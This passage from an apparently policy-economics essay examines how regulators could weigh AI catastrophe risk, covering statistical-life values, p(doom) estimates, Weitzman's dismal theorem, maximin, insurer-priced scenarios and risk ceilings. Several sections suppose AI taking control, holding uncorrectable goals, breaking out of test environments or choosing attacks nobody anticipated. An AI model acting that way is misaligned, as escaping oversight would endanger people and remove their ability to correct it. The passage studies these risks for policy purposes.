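
| American deaths | Loss at 13 million dollars each | Break-even probability per year |
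|---|---|---|
| 77,000 | 1 trillion dollars | 1 in 200 |
| 1 million | 13 trillion | 1 in 2,600 |
| 34 million | 442 trillion | 1 in 88,000 |
| 340 million | 4.4 quadrillion | 1 in 884,000 |

With a threshold of about one in 900,000, almost any rule that plausibly reduced the risk of extinction would pass. Before accepting that result, an analyst should ask whether the value of a statistical life still applies at this scale.

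The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay 130 dollars to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay 13 million dollars to prevent one expected death. Few of them could each pay 13 million dollars to avoid certain death. Multiplying 13 million dollars by the US population gives 4.4 quadrillion dollars, which is more than 100 times the country's yearly output and so more than it could ever pay.

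This objection is weaker than it looks, because no one has to pay such a sum. At the break-even point, the rule costs each American about 3 dollars a year and cuts their yearly risk of death by one in 4.4 million, which is well within the range of small payments for small risks. The objection becomes serious when the rule removes a large risk. For a cut of 1 percentage point, the standard value implies a payment of 130,000 dollars per person, more than most people earn in a year. The analyst then has to model what people could afford to pay instead of multiplying the standard value by the cut in risk.

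Estimates of the value of a statistical life also come from risks that people face separately, mostly at work. A worker who accepts a dangerous job expects family and society to carry on after a fatal accident. Because extinction would end those too, people may pay more to prevent it than to prevent the same risk to themselves alone. That would lower the break-even probability further, as would counting foreigners, who are about 96 percent of the people at risk, or future generations, who are nearly all of the people who might ever live.

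In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments spend far too little on prevention, even if the benefits to future generations are ignored. In their example, a package of measures costing less than 400 billion dollars lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point over a decade. If the catastrophe would kill every American, then at 13 million dollars per life, that reduction is worth 4.4 trillion dollars. Even if the package achieved only a tenth as much, it would be worth 440 billion dollars, which is still more than it costs.

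Shulman and Thornley recommend that governments go only a little beyond ordinary cost-benefit analysis, by adding a modest sum for people's altruistic concern about the future. They argue that a state that gave future generations their full weight might impose sacrifices that present voters would never accept. The weak point in their argument is the judgement that the measures would reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. If the true figure were a hundredth as large, the measures would fail the cost-benefit test.

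### How much AI risk economic models accept

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a risk of death of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts put the risk from AI over the next decade at least that high. Jones also calculates from the value of a statistical life that people would give up more than a year's income to remove a 1 percent risk of death. If that risk were spread over two decades, spending 5 percent of output a year could be justified.

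Jones then built a model in which spending lowers the risk with diminishing returns, and the best share of output to spend was often above 5 percent. Five percent of US output is about 1.5 trillion dollars a year, some 1,500 times the cost of the illustrative rule. The result depends on how much risk the money removes. If safety research or regulation had no effect, the best amount to spend would be zero, however high the risk.

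Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much danger society should accept in exchange for faster growth. They imagine a planner who cares only about human wellbeing and chooses between two futures. In one, people keep control of important decisions and consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. In the other, AI takes over. With probability p it kills everyone at once, and otherwise consumption grows by 30 percent a year. If W₀ is the total discounted wellbeing in the first future and W₁ the total in the second when all goes well, the planner is indifferent when:

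(1 − p) × W₁ = W₀, or p = 1 − W₀ / W₁

In the case Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, wellbeing is discounted at 3 percent a year, η is 1.5, and the highest acceptable probability of extinction is 0.28 percent. Other values of η change this probability enormously.

| η | Highest acceptable probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When η is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much people consume. People already near that limit would gain little from becoming a thousand times richer compared with what they would lose by dying. When η is 1, there is no limit, and enough growth can compensate for almost any risk.

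The threshold also depends on how close people already are to the highest possible wellbeing, which the table does not show. The published results are consistent with a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times the level at which the model counts life as no better than death. This is like assuming that the average person consumes 47,000 dollars a year and that the break-even level is one dollar a year. People then already have more than 99 percent of the highest possible wellbeing. If the break-even level were 1,000 dollars a year and nothing else changed, the acceptable probability would rise from 0.28 percent to about 9 percent. The 0.28 percent figure is therefore much less certain than its two decimal places imply.

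Discounting also has a large effect. The same planner would accept AI that was certain to cause extinction if it happened at least 196 years after the takeover. At a 3 percent discount rate, all the wellbeing after that date carries only about 0.28 percent of the total weight. The model also leaves out medical progress. If AI cured diseases, it would save lives as well as put them at risk, and the planner would accept more risk.

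Growiec and Prettner then ask what the planner would pay to make AI safe if nobody could stop its development. They use an η of 1, which gives the lowest payments. To remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption in every future year. Even for smaller risks, 1 percent at the takeover and 1 percent fifty years later, the payment is at least 10 percent of consumption. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and cite an estimate that it spent about 50 million dollars in 2020.

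That conclusion is plausible, but the model only partly supports it, because the model values removing a risk completely and does not estimate how much risk each extra dollar removes. A regulator also cannot use 0.28 percent as a break-even probability for a rule. That figure is the limit for a single gamble whose alternative is to keep AI from taking over at all, while a rule changes the odds a little each year.

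### Where the probabilities come from

Each of these methods needs a probability, and published estimates differ by a factor of thousands. Some come from surveys. In 2023, researchers led by Katja Grace surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. When the question mentioned humans' inability to control AI, the median was 10 percent. This change in wording doubled the median, even though the second question described a narrower event.

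Forecasting groups give lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and AI experts put it at 3 percent. Their estimates for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity were about 2 and 12 percent, respectively. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast in March 2026 was a 5 percent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 of the 5 percentage points.

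Individual estimates vary even more. Growiec and Prettner take their examples from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI, which gives the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate of the risk as below 0.01 percent and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's as 50 percent. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk from AI at about 10 percent. The next table treats each figure as a probability of extinction by 2100, spreads it evenly over 75 years, and applies the illustrative rule with a loss of 4.4 quadrillion dollars.

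| Source | Probability by 2100 | Per year | Rule's expected benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Below 0.01% | Below 1 in 750,000 | Below 1.2 billion dollars |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 | 45 billion |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | 3% | 1 in 2,500 | 360 billion |
| Ord | 10% | 1 in 700 | 1.2 trillion |
| Hinton | 50% | 1 in 110 | 8.2 trillion |

The rule passes narrowly even at LeCun's upper limit. At Hinton's figure, the method values the rule at $24,000 a year for every American, more than many households could pay, so the multiplication no longer makes sense.

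These figures are for extinction and cannot simply replace the 0.5 percent threshold for a 1 trillion dollar loss. A loss that large must be at least as likely as extinction, and is probably far more likely. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 1 in 2,500 a year could easily put the probability of a trillion dollar disaster at 1 in 100.

None of the sources is reliable enough to settle how likely a catastrophe is. Researchers who answer surveys know the technology but have no record as forecasters. Superforecasters have a record, but they underestimated recent AI progress more than experts did, and their tournament took place before most of that progress. Metaculus users risk no points by predicting survival, because they could not be scored after an extinction. The heads of AI companies have a stake in how dangerous and how powerful their products seem. Research cited by Growiec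 and Prettner finds that some experts see AI as a tool people can control and others see it as an agent they cannot, so an average of the two groups' estimates would reflect neither group's view.

Splitting the probability into steps makes the disagreement easier to examine. In Growiec and Prettner's version, extinction requires that AI able to do all human work arrives (p₁), that it takes control (p₂), and that its goals either conflict with human interests from the start (p₃) or come to do so later without anyone being able to correct them (p₄):

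p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Someone who assigns each step a probability of 50 percent gets a total of about 19 percent. Someone else who is certain that such AI will arrive, but gives it a 30 percent chance of taking control, a 30 percent chance of bad goals at the start and a 50 percent chance of uncorrectable goals later, gets almost the same total. These two people would still favor different rules because they think the danger lies at different steps.

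The steps also matter for estimating f, the fraction by which a rule cuts the risk. Suppose all four probabilities are 50 percent and a testing rule lowers the chance of bad goals at the start by a fifth, to 40 percent. The total risk falls only from 18.75 to 17.5 percent, a cut of about 7 percent, because some of the systems that pass the tests go wrong later. An analyst who assumed that the total risk fell by 20 percent would overstate the rule's benefit threefold.

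## Deciding when the probability is unknown

Published estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of thousands, and an analyst may reasonably decide that none of them is reliable enough to use in calculating an expected loss. Economists use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where nobody can assign probabilities with reasonable confidence. Climate economists debated this problem long before AI regulators faced it, because one of them concluded that it could make the expected loss infinite.

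### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, set out the argument known as the dismal theorem, which starts from a quantity whose spread is unknown. Suppose that consumption growth follows a bell curve with a known average. If economists also know its spread, the chance of a result ten standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 10^23. If they have to estimate the spread from ten past observations, the chance of a result that far down rises to about 1 in 1.3 million, because the true spread may be much larger than the estimate.

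Because the spread is unknown, the distribution has a fat tail, in which outcomes become less likely so slowly as they get more extreme that the extremes can dominate the average. More observations thin the tail, but no finite number removes it.

In the formula behind the Ramsey rule, the value of an extra dollar rises by a factor of 2^η each time consumption halves, and it rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. To find the expected value of an extra dollar in the future, economists multiply its value at each level of consumption by the probability of that level and add up the results. If the tail is thin, the sum is finite, because the probability of deeper falls in consumption shrinks faster than the dollar's value grows. With Weitzman's fat tail, the value grows faster and the sum is infinite. If η is above 1, the expected loss of wellbeing is infinite too, and under a strict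 cost-benefit analysis, society should give up nearly everything today to make the future a little safer.

Weitzman avoided an infinite result by adding a figure for what people would pay to reduce the risk that civilisation ends, much like the value of a statistical life. This figure is presumably very large, and he thought it could matter more than the discount rate.

As a rough example, he averaged 22 studies and estimated a 5 percent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by more than 7 degrees, and a 1 percent chance of more than 10 degrees. After allowing for gases released by thawing soils, he raised those thresholds to 10 and 20 degrees. He called these figures "wildly uncertain", but an analyst who ignored everything above 6 degrees would leave out the outcomes that matter most.

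### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus, who built the first economic models of climate change, accepted that Weitzman had raised an important point but thought that the theorem's conditions rarely hold. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, showed in a simplified version when they do. Let the probability density of consumption c near zero be proportional to c^k, so that a lower k means a fatter tail. The expected loss of wellbeing is then finite if:

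2 + k − η > 0

Suppose k is 1 and η is 3.5. Each further halving of consumption is then a quarter as likely as the last but about 5.7 times as bad. It therefore adds 41 percent more to the expected loss than the previous halving, and the total grows without limit. If k is 1.5 and η is 2.5, each halving adds half as much as the one before, and the total is finite. In this version, a fat tail does not by itself make the expected loss infinite.

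Nordhaus also objected to Weitzman's assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. Under that assumption, society should pay 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid however small the probability that it would hit the Earth, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like that, so Nordhaus preferred to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so. He then looked at evidence on the tails. Records of ancient climates put an upper limit on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and the distribution of past collapses in consumption did not have a fat enough tail to produce the infinite result.

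His last objection, that the theorem does not compare policies, matters most to regulators. If the worst asteroids would hit whatever anyone did, they do not affect the choice between policies, however much they add to the expected loss.

The economist Robert Pindyck made a related reply in a 2011 symposium with both men. He thought it made little sense for the value of a dollar to rise without limit. Any upper limit on that value removes the infinity, and a thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

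An upper limit solves less of the problem than it seems to, because analysts have to choose where to put it. In the first example above, suppose that wellbeing stops falling once consumption reaches 1/128 of today's level. Lowering that floor to 1/16,384 multiplies the expected loss by about 12, and nobody has data for choosing between the two floors. Weitzman (2011) wrote in the same symposium that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities. The simple idea that rare extremes can decide the result still holds after all these replies.

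### Whether the theorem applies to AI

Weitzman's first step fits AI better than it fits the climate, since AI has no equivalent of the ancient climate record that could limit the tail. The later steps fit less well because the value of a statistical life is finite, so an analyst who applies it to extinction gets a very large total but not an infinite one.

Treating the loss from a catastrophe as infinite would also not help in choosing a rule. If a rule cut the probability of the catastrophe by a fifth, the remaining expected loss would still be infinite. If the rule slowed AI progress, it might leave people exposed to another catastrophe, such as a pandemic that better AI would have stopped, and then the expected loss would be infinite with or without the rule.

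Fat tails can decide the result even when every figure is finite. Suppose an AI loss of at least 1 trillion dollars has a yearly probability of 0.1 percent, the probability falls by a factor of ten with each tenfold increase in the loss, and the illustrative rule cuts all of these probabilities by a fifth. The table shows how the rule's yearly benefit depends on the largest loss the analyst considers.

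| Largest loss considered | Expected loss averted per year | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion dollars | 0.46 billion dollars | −0.54 billion dollars |
| 100 trillion | 0.92 billion | −0.08 billion |
| 1,000 trillion | 1.38 billion | 0.38 billion |

Each tenfold increase in the largest loss considered adds the same amount to the expected loss, so the result depends on where the analyst sets that limit. The rule passes only if the analyst considers losses above about 150 trillion dollars, which is more than the world produces in a year. An agency should therefore report the largest loss it considered and show how the result changes when it raises that limit.

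### Break-even analysis in homeland security

American regulators have long dealt with unknown probabilities when writing counterterrorism rules. The Department of Homeland Security usually cannot estimate how often terrorists would strike without a given rule, such as one on passenger screening or travel documents. Its analysts instead describe several possible attacks, put a dollar value on the deaths and damage from each, and calculate how often the rule would have to prevent each kind of attack to pay for itself.

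Suppose that a screening rule costs 200 million dollars a year. If analysts count only deaths, at 13 million dollars each, the results would be:

| Attack | Loss | Attacks the rule must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb that kills 10 people | 130 million dollars | About 3 every 2 years |
| Bomb that kills 150 people on an airliner | 1.95 billion | About 1 every 10 years |
| Coordinated attack that kills 3,000 people | 39 billion | 1 every 195 years |

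Comparing these frequencies with the historical record can weaken the case for a rule. In 2011 the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied the method to the increase in American homeland security spending since 2001. They calculated that, to justify its cost, the extra spending would have to stop more than four attacks a day on the scale of the car bombing attempted in Times Square in 2010.

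Break-even analysis is weaker for the largest attacks. A threshold of one attack prevented in 195 years doesn't show whether the screening would stop any attack, though it seems easy to meet. It combines two unknowns, the frequency of attacks without the rule and the share that the rule would prevent. The illustrative AI rule breaks even if it prevents one trillion-dollar catastrophe every 1,000 years. Because the rule prevents a fifth of catastrophes, this is the same test as a baseline probability of 0.5 percent a year, though it sounds easier. An agency should state the two unknowns separately.

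Break-even analysis still leaves officials to judge the probability themselves, and several other methods give them more help with that.

### Scenarios and the least bad worst case

The 2003 Circular A-4 advises agencies to present a range of plausible scenarios when they cannot assign probabilities. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, complains that the circular does not explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results. The table shows the difficulty by comparing four options under three yearly probabilities of the trillion-dollar catastrophe. Each entry is the option's cost plus the remaining expected loss, in billions of dollars a year.

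| Option | Probability 0% | Probability 1% | Probability 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Illustrative rule (costs 1 billion, cuts the risk by a fifth) | 1 | 9 | 41 |
| The same rule, with 10 billion a year in delayed benefits | 11 | 19 | 51 |
| Stricter rule (costs 11 billion, cuts the risk by half) | 11 | 16 | 36 |

No option is best in every column. A regulator using maximin takes the largest figure in each row, which is that option's worst case, and picks the option where it is smallest. Here that is the stricter rule, at 36 billion dollars. Maximin does not require probabilities for the scenarios, but the choice depends on the worst scenario the regulator is willing to consider. If the last column showed 3 percent instead of 5, maximin would favor the illustrative rule by 1 billion dollars.

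Maximin also gives a perverse answer when analysts apply it to final outcomes. The catastrophe could still happen under every option in the table, so the worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 billion dollars with no rule and 1,001 billion with the illustrative rule. Maximin would therefore reject every rule that makes the catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. It makes sense for such rules only if analysts apply it to expected losses under different probabilities, as in the table.

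Farber calls maximin "a blunt tool" where precaution is expensive. He also describes a RAND Corporation method for finding robust policies, which perform reasonably well in many possible futures. Analysts run a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, search for the conditions under which a policy fails, redesign the policy and run the model again.

The table is a small example of this. The illustrative rule is never more than 5 billion dollars worse than the best option in any column, whereas having no rule can be 14 billion worse and the stricter rule 11 billion worse. A search for failures would also show that the illustrative rule is worse than having no rule, even at a 5 percent probability, if delay costs more than 9 billion dollars a year. The agency could then look for a version that lets developers finish some tests after release. Robustness still depends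 on which futures the analysts include, so a narrow set can make a fragile policy look safe.

### Weighting the worst and best cases

Another method combines the worst case and the best case. Farber sees several advantages in it, though he thinks it unclear whether any one method will prove the most useful in all situations. The decision-maker gives the worst case a weight, written α, and the best case the remaining weight, 1 − α. For each option the analyst calculates:

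Score = α × (worst expected cost) + (1 − α) × (best expected cost)

The preferred option is the one with the lowest score. An α of 1 is the same as maximin, and an α of 0 gives weight only to the best case.

For the illustrative rule, the yearly probability is somewhere between 0 and 5 percent. Without the rule, the expected yearly cost is 50 billion dollars at worst and zero at best, so if the worst case gets weight α, the score is 50α. With the rule, the expected cost is 41 billion at worst and 1 billion at best, so the score is 1 + 40α. The rule has the lower score when the worst case gets more than 10 percent of the weight.

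If the rule also delays benefits worth 10 billion dollars a year, its score becomes 11 + 40α, which is worse than the 50α for having no rule at every weight from 0 to 1. Even a regulator who considered only the most dangerous case would reject the rule, because with the delay it costs more than it saves. The stricter rule in the table costs just as much but halves the risk, so it beats having no rule once the worst case gets more than 44 percent of the weight.

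The weighting still amounts to choosing a probability. With a best case of zero, giving 10 percent of the weight to a 5 percent worst case is equivalent to assuming a probability of 0.5 percent, the rule's ordinary break-even point. The upper limit therefore matters as much as the weight. If the worst case were 20 percent a year, the illustrative rule would be preferred at any weight above 2.5 percent, and the version with delayed benefits at any weight above 27.5 percent.

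Farber's case for the method is mostly about who makes the decision. Officials decide what the best and worst plausible outcomes are and how pessimistic to be. Voters and journalists can understand and criticise these judgements, which is harder when experts have built them into a technical model.

Farber also defends giving extra weight to the worst case. In a classic experiment, people can bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls or on one with an unknown mixture. Most prefer the known urn whichever colour they have to bet on. These choices are inconsistent, since the unknown urn cannot be both less than half red and less than half blue. Farber thinks such caution is more reasonable outside the laboratory. If two models of a situation give very different answers, people probably do not understand the situation, and the truth may lie outside both models.

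The method also guards against losing a very good outcome, which matters for a technology with large possible benefits. But it scores each option separately, and this can distort the comparison. Suppose delay might cost anything from zero to 10 billion dollars a year. The rule's worst case then combines the catastrophe with the most expensive delay, at 51 billion dollars, and its best case is still 1 billion. Its score is 1 + 50α, which is 1 billion dollars worse than having no rule at every weight α, even though the rule might cause no delay.

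Farber describes two refinements that use more information. One also gives weight to the middle of the range, where analysts may trust their estimates. If the middle estimate is 0.3 percent and gets 80 percent of the weight, while a best case of zero and a worst case of 5 percent get 10 percent each, the combined probability is 0.74 percent and the illustrative rule passes. The other gives a probability to each possible distribution and adds a penalty for not knowing which is right. This works when analysts have a short list of models and believe one of them is correct, but they have no such list for AI.

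### Asking insurers to price invented disasters

All these methods assume that someone can list what might go wrong. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that no such list exists for frontier AI, because many possible disasters have never happened and no one has thought of them. They propose that one group write detailed accounts of imaginary disasters and another, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate how likely and costly each would be.

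Their example is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, through which the US government shares the cost of very large terrorist attacks with insurers. Since 2016 the Treasury has collected data from insurers every year, and as part of this "data call" it describes a hypothetical attack and asks each insurer how much it would lose. One scenario was a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium across Atlanta, with the street corner, amount of explosive and wind direction specified.

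Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe the current exercise. Insurers have had to take part since 2017, except those earning less than 10 million dollars from the relevant kinds of cover, and at least 90 percent respond. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. Insurers estimate their total losses and how much the government would have to pay. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, estimated losses exceeded 240 billion dollars. The whole programme costs 4 to 7 million dollars a year.

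For AI, an agency would write a scenario, such as a terrorist using a model to design a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. Underwriters would estimate its yearly probability and the loss it would cause. The agency would add the result to a running total, publish the result with the new total, and repeat this with a new scenario.

In their mathematical model, Carpenter and colleagues divide disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. The expected yearly loss from a disaster is its frequency, λ, times its average size, ξ. An analyst who does not write scenarios notices each imagined disaster only with some probability π, and therefore underestimates the expected loss by:

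(1 − π) × λ × ξ, summed over the imagined disasters

Suppose that underwriters priced three separate AI scenarios as follows.

| Invented scenario | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a subway | 1 in 500 | 50 billion dollars | 0.1 billion dollars |
| Attack on cloud providers | 1 in 100 | 200 billion | 2 billion |
| Release of a new pathogen | 1 in 2,000 | 4 trillion | 2 billion |

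The expected losses from the three scenarios total 4.1 billion dollars a year. An analyst with a 30 percent chance of noticing each scenario would estimate about 1.2 billion on average. If the illustrative rule cut all three probabilities by a fifth, it would avert 820 million dollars a year, slightly less than it costs. With a fourth scenario that had an expected loss of 1 billion dollars, the rule would pass the cost-benefit test.

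A rule that fails on the scenarios written so far may therefore pass on a longer list, and nobody can know when the list is complete. Double counting can also distort the total, because two scenarios may describe much the same disaster. An agency would have to publish how it chose the scenarios and check that they do not overlap.

Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriters to restrain exaggeration by scenario writers, who may be drawn to dramatic stories. Underwriters have money at stake and can give an implausible story a very low probability. This seems right for disasters that resemble what insurers already cover, such as a cyberattack or a power cut, but doubtful for an AI that escapes human control, because underwriters have no more experience of that than anyone else.

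The model cannot test whether the underwriters' estimates are right, because it uses those estimates to measure the error of the analyst who writes no scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random mistakes by underwriters but assume that the mistakes average out to zero, and they acknowledge that no real event provides a check. They also assume that the average loss is finite, which excludes Weitzman's problem. The model treats disasters as independent, although one successful attack may encourage others, and it gives no extra weight to avoiding very large losses. It also leaves out the possibility that a hostile AI would choose an attack nobody had written down.

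In the existing programme, the Treasury asks insurers mainly for losses, so a version for AI would also have to ask for probabilities, which are harder to estimate. Insurers also report only what their policies would pay, which leaves out uninsured damage and most of the value of the lives lost. An AI data call would probably be most useful for estimating L, the size of the loss, and for finding weak points that governments and companies could fix in advance. Those uses alone would make it worth trying at a few million dollars a year.

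### Tiny probabilities and the limits of precaution

The economist James Broughel thinks that multiplying probabilities by losses stops working when the loss is human extinction. His *Rules for Robots* compares the argument for AI rules to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which someone extracts money by making an almost certainly false promise of an enormous reward. If any reduction in the chance of extinction is worth any cost, the argument can justify anything and leaves no room to debate which policy is best.

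Suppose an advocate counts 10 quadrillion people who might live in the future and asserts that a rule lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. On those assumptions, the rule saves 10,000 expected lives, worth $130 billion at $13 million each. No experiment could distinguish that reduction from zero.

Broughel would set the cost-benefit calculation aside in such cases and require evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. He expects most muggings to fail this test. He accepts that strict rules can make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

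Broughel's objection is strong against rules whose whole case depends on an immense loss and an untestable effect, but it has little force if a rule passes on ordinary losses alone. To pass, the illustrative rule needs a 0.5 percent yearly chance of a 1 trillion dollar loss, about the scale of risk that governments already insure against. An agency can answer the objection by calculating the result without extinction first and listing any benefit from preventing extinction separately. It should treat the costs the same way, because an opponent could equally claim that a short delay has a tiny chance of depriving humanity of a limitless future.

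The demand for evidence is harder to meet for the worst disasters, because there can be no previous case of an AI causing extinction. Tests and smaller incidents can provide evidence about individual steps toward disaster, such as whether AI agents break out of their test environments, and regulators could reasonably accept this evidence in place of a complete example.

Broughel also prefers building resilience, the wealth and flexibility that help a society recover from many kinds of harm, to preventing particular harms. He lists eight combinations of how dangerous general AI might be and how feasible a solution is. He finds resilience better in four of them and prevention clearly better in none, so he concludes that resilience should be the default. But in those four cases either the technology is impossible or harmless, or no policy could achieve its goal, so prevention could not have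 been the better strategy. He also counts the cases without weighing how likely each one is, and resilience cannot help after extinction.

The law professor John McGinnis made a different case against regulating for existential risk in a 2010 essay. He doubted that countries could verify compliance with limits on AI research, because software is easier to hide than weapons factories. Limits would then restrain only the countries that obeyed them and could give the lead to those most likely to misuse the technology. He also expected AI to help people foresee and prevent other catastrophes, and he wanted governments to fund research on safe AI instead of restricting AI in general.

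McGinnis's argument is more about the effect of a rule than the probability of a catastrophe. If there is a 20 percent chance that the illustrative rule backfires and raises the risk by a fifth instead of lowering it by a fifth, the expected cut in risk falls from 20 to 12 percent and the break-even probability rises from 0.5 to 0.83 percent. If backfiring is as likely as success, no probability of catastrophe can justify the rule. His point about hiding research has weakened since 2010, because training a frontier model now takes data centres that inspectors could find, but it still applies to models that anyone can download. The case for funding safety research is compatible with many rules, including those that only require companies to publish what they do.

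Supporters of regulation often rely on the precautionary principle, under which governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the principle is part of general international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI because of the possible risk of extinction. Even if they are right, governments would still have to decide how much to spend and which rule to adopt.

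The law professor Cass Sunstein has long criticised the precautionary principle for ignoring the risks that precaution creates. Broughel repeats the criticism and adds the example of golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by up to ten years, and people in poor countries died as a result.

But Sunstein supports some precaution against catastrophes. Farber traces the increasingly strict versions that Sunstein proposed. In the mildest, regulators must consider very unlikely catastrophes. In the next, they also pay for a margin of safety, as people buy insurance, and the size of the margin depends on its cost. In the strictest, they identify the worst case and try to eliminate it, which Sunstein thinks is sensible only sometimes. More recently, he has supported maximin for some catastrophic risks, with safeguards against its misuse.

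Cost is the most useful of these limits for AI rules. In the earlier table, the illustrative rule greatly reduces the worst-case loss for 1 billion dollars a year, so it works well as insurance. The version with 10 billion dollars in delayed benefits makes the worst case worse, so Sunstein's approach gives no reason to adopt it.

### Fixed risk ceilings

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants often set a maximum acceptable level of risk, called a risk threshold, and require companies to stay below it. The threshold applies whatever the cost, whereas under cost-benefit analysis a high risk is acceptable if reducing it would cost too much.

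*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of thresholds from other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. In the British nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting further safety measures unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

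Suppose that a government set a ceiling of 0.1 percent a year for the trillion-dollar AI catastrophe. The two tests would give different instructions.

| Yearly probability without the rule | Cost-benefit test of the illustrative rule | Ceiling of 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | Reject | No further action |
| 0.25% | Reject | Cut the risk by at least 60 percent |
| 5% | Adopt, leaving a risk of 4 percent | Cut the risk by at least 98 percent |

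In the second row, cutting the risk to 0.1 percent would avert only 1.5 billion dollars in expected losses a year. If the cut cost 20 billion, a cost-benefit analyst would call the ceiling wasteful. In the last row, the illustrative rule is well worth its cost but leaves the public exposed to a very high risk, and a supporter of ceilings would say that no one should be allowed to impose such a risk on strangers. The British middle zone is a compromise between these two approaches. If "grossly disproportionate" meant costs more than ten times the benefits, the illustrative rule would be mandatory at any probability above 0.05 percent.

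Even with a ceiling, the regulator needs a probability to know whether a developer is above it. Aircraft engineers can test components thousands of times, but ten years without an AI catastrophe would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly probability above about 26 percent. The published estimates do not help much either, because they lead to different verdicts. If the British nuclear limits were applied to AI extinction, the Metaculus forecast of about 1 in 2,500 a year would be unacceptable, while the superforecasters' 1 in 20,000 would fall in the middle zone.

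Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk ceilings. A company that fixes a limit in advance cannot decide afterwards that a high risk is acceptable, regulators can treat cyber and biological risks consistently, and developers can choose the cheapest way to comply. But companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates, which regulators would find hard to check.

Koessler and colleagues (2024) recommend that, for now, risk estimates inform decisions but not settle them. Developers would use a risk ceiling to set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards. Testers can measure a model's abilities far more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of a disaster. Several developers already use capability thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues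 found that they mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and rarely how likely that was. A threshold set that way can be too strict if other obstacles would stop an attacker, or too loose if many people would try.

A government would also have to decide whether a ceiling applies to each developer or to all of them together. If five developers each exactly met an annual limit of 0.1 percent, the total annual probability of a catastrophe would be about 0.5 percent, which is high enough for the illustrative rule's benefits to cover its costs.

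## Regulating now or later

In two years, officials may know much more about the probability of an AI catastrophe. A government that declines to adopt a rule now can usually adopt one later, so the alternative to acting now is often a better-informed rule. Most of the calculations so far compare the illustrative rule with no rule for the whole period.

Livermore (2013) found the same gap in American decisions on offshore oil drilling, which officials often treated as a now-or-never choice. A government that leaves oil in the ground can still drill it later, when it knows more about prices, extraction costs and environmental damage. Drilling today is therefore justified only if it is better than both drilling later and never drilling.

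### A ten-year example

Suppose the yearly probability of the trillion-dollar catastrophe is equally likely to be 2 percent or zero, and researchers will find out which after two years, whatever the government does. At 2 percent, the illustrative rule averts 4 billion dollars a year in expected losses and costs 1 billion, for a net gain of 3 billion. At zero, it costs 1 billion a year and averts nothing. The table shows undiscounted ten-year totals in billions of dollars.

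| Strategy | Probability is 2 percent | Probability is zero | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now, permanently | 30 | −10 | 10 |
| Wait two years, then adopt it only if needed | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| Adopt it now, and repeal it after two years if unneeded | 30 | −2 | 14 |
| Wait two years, then take two more to legislate | 18 | 0 | 9 |

The permanent rule is worth 10 billion dollars compared with never acting and 1 billion compared with the slow legislature, but it loses 2 billion compared with a government that would wait and then act if necessary. The no-action baseline should therefore include a forecast of later regulation.

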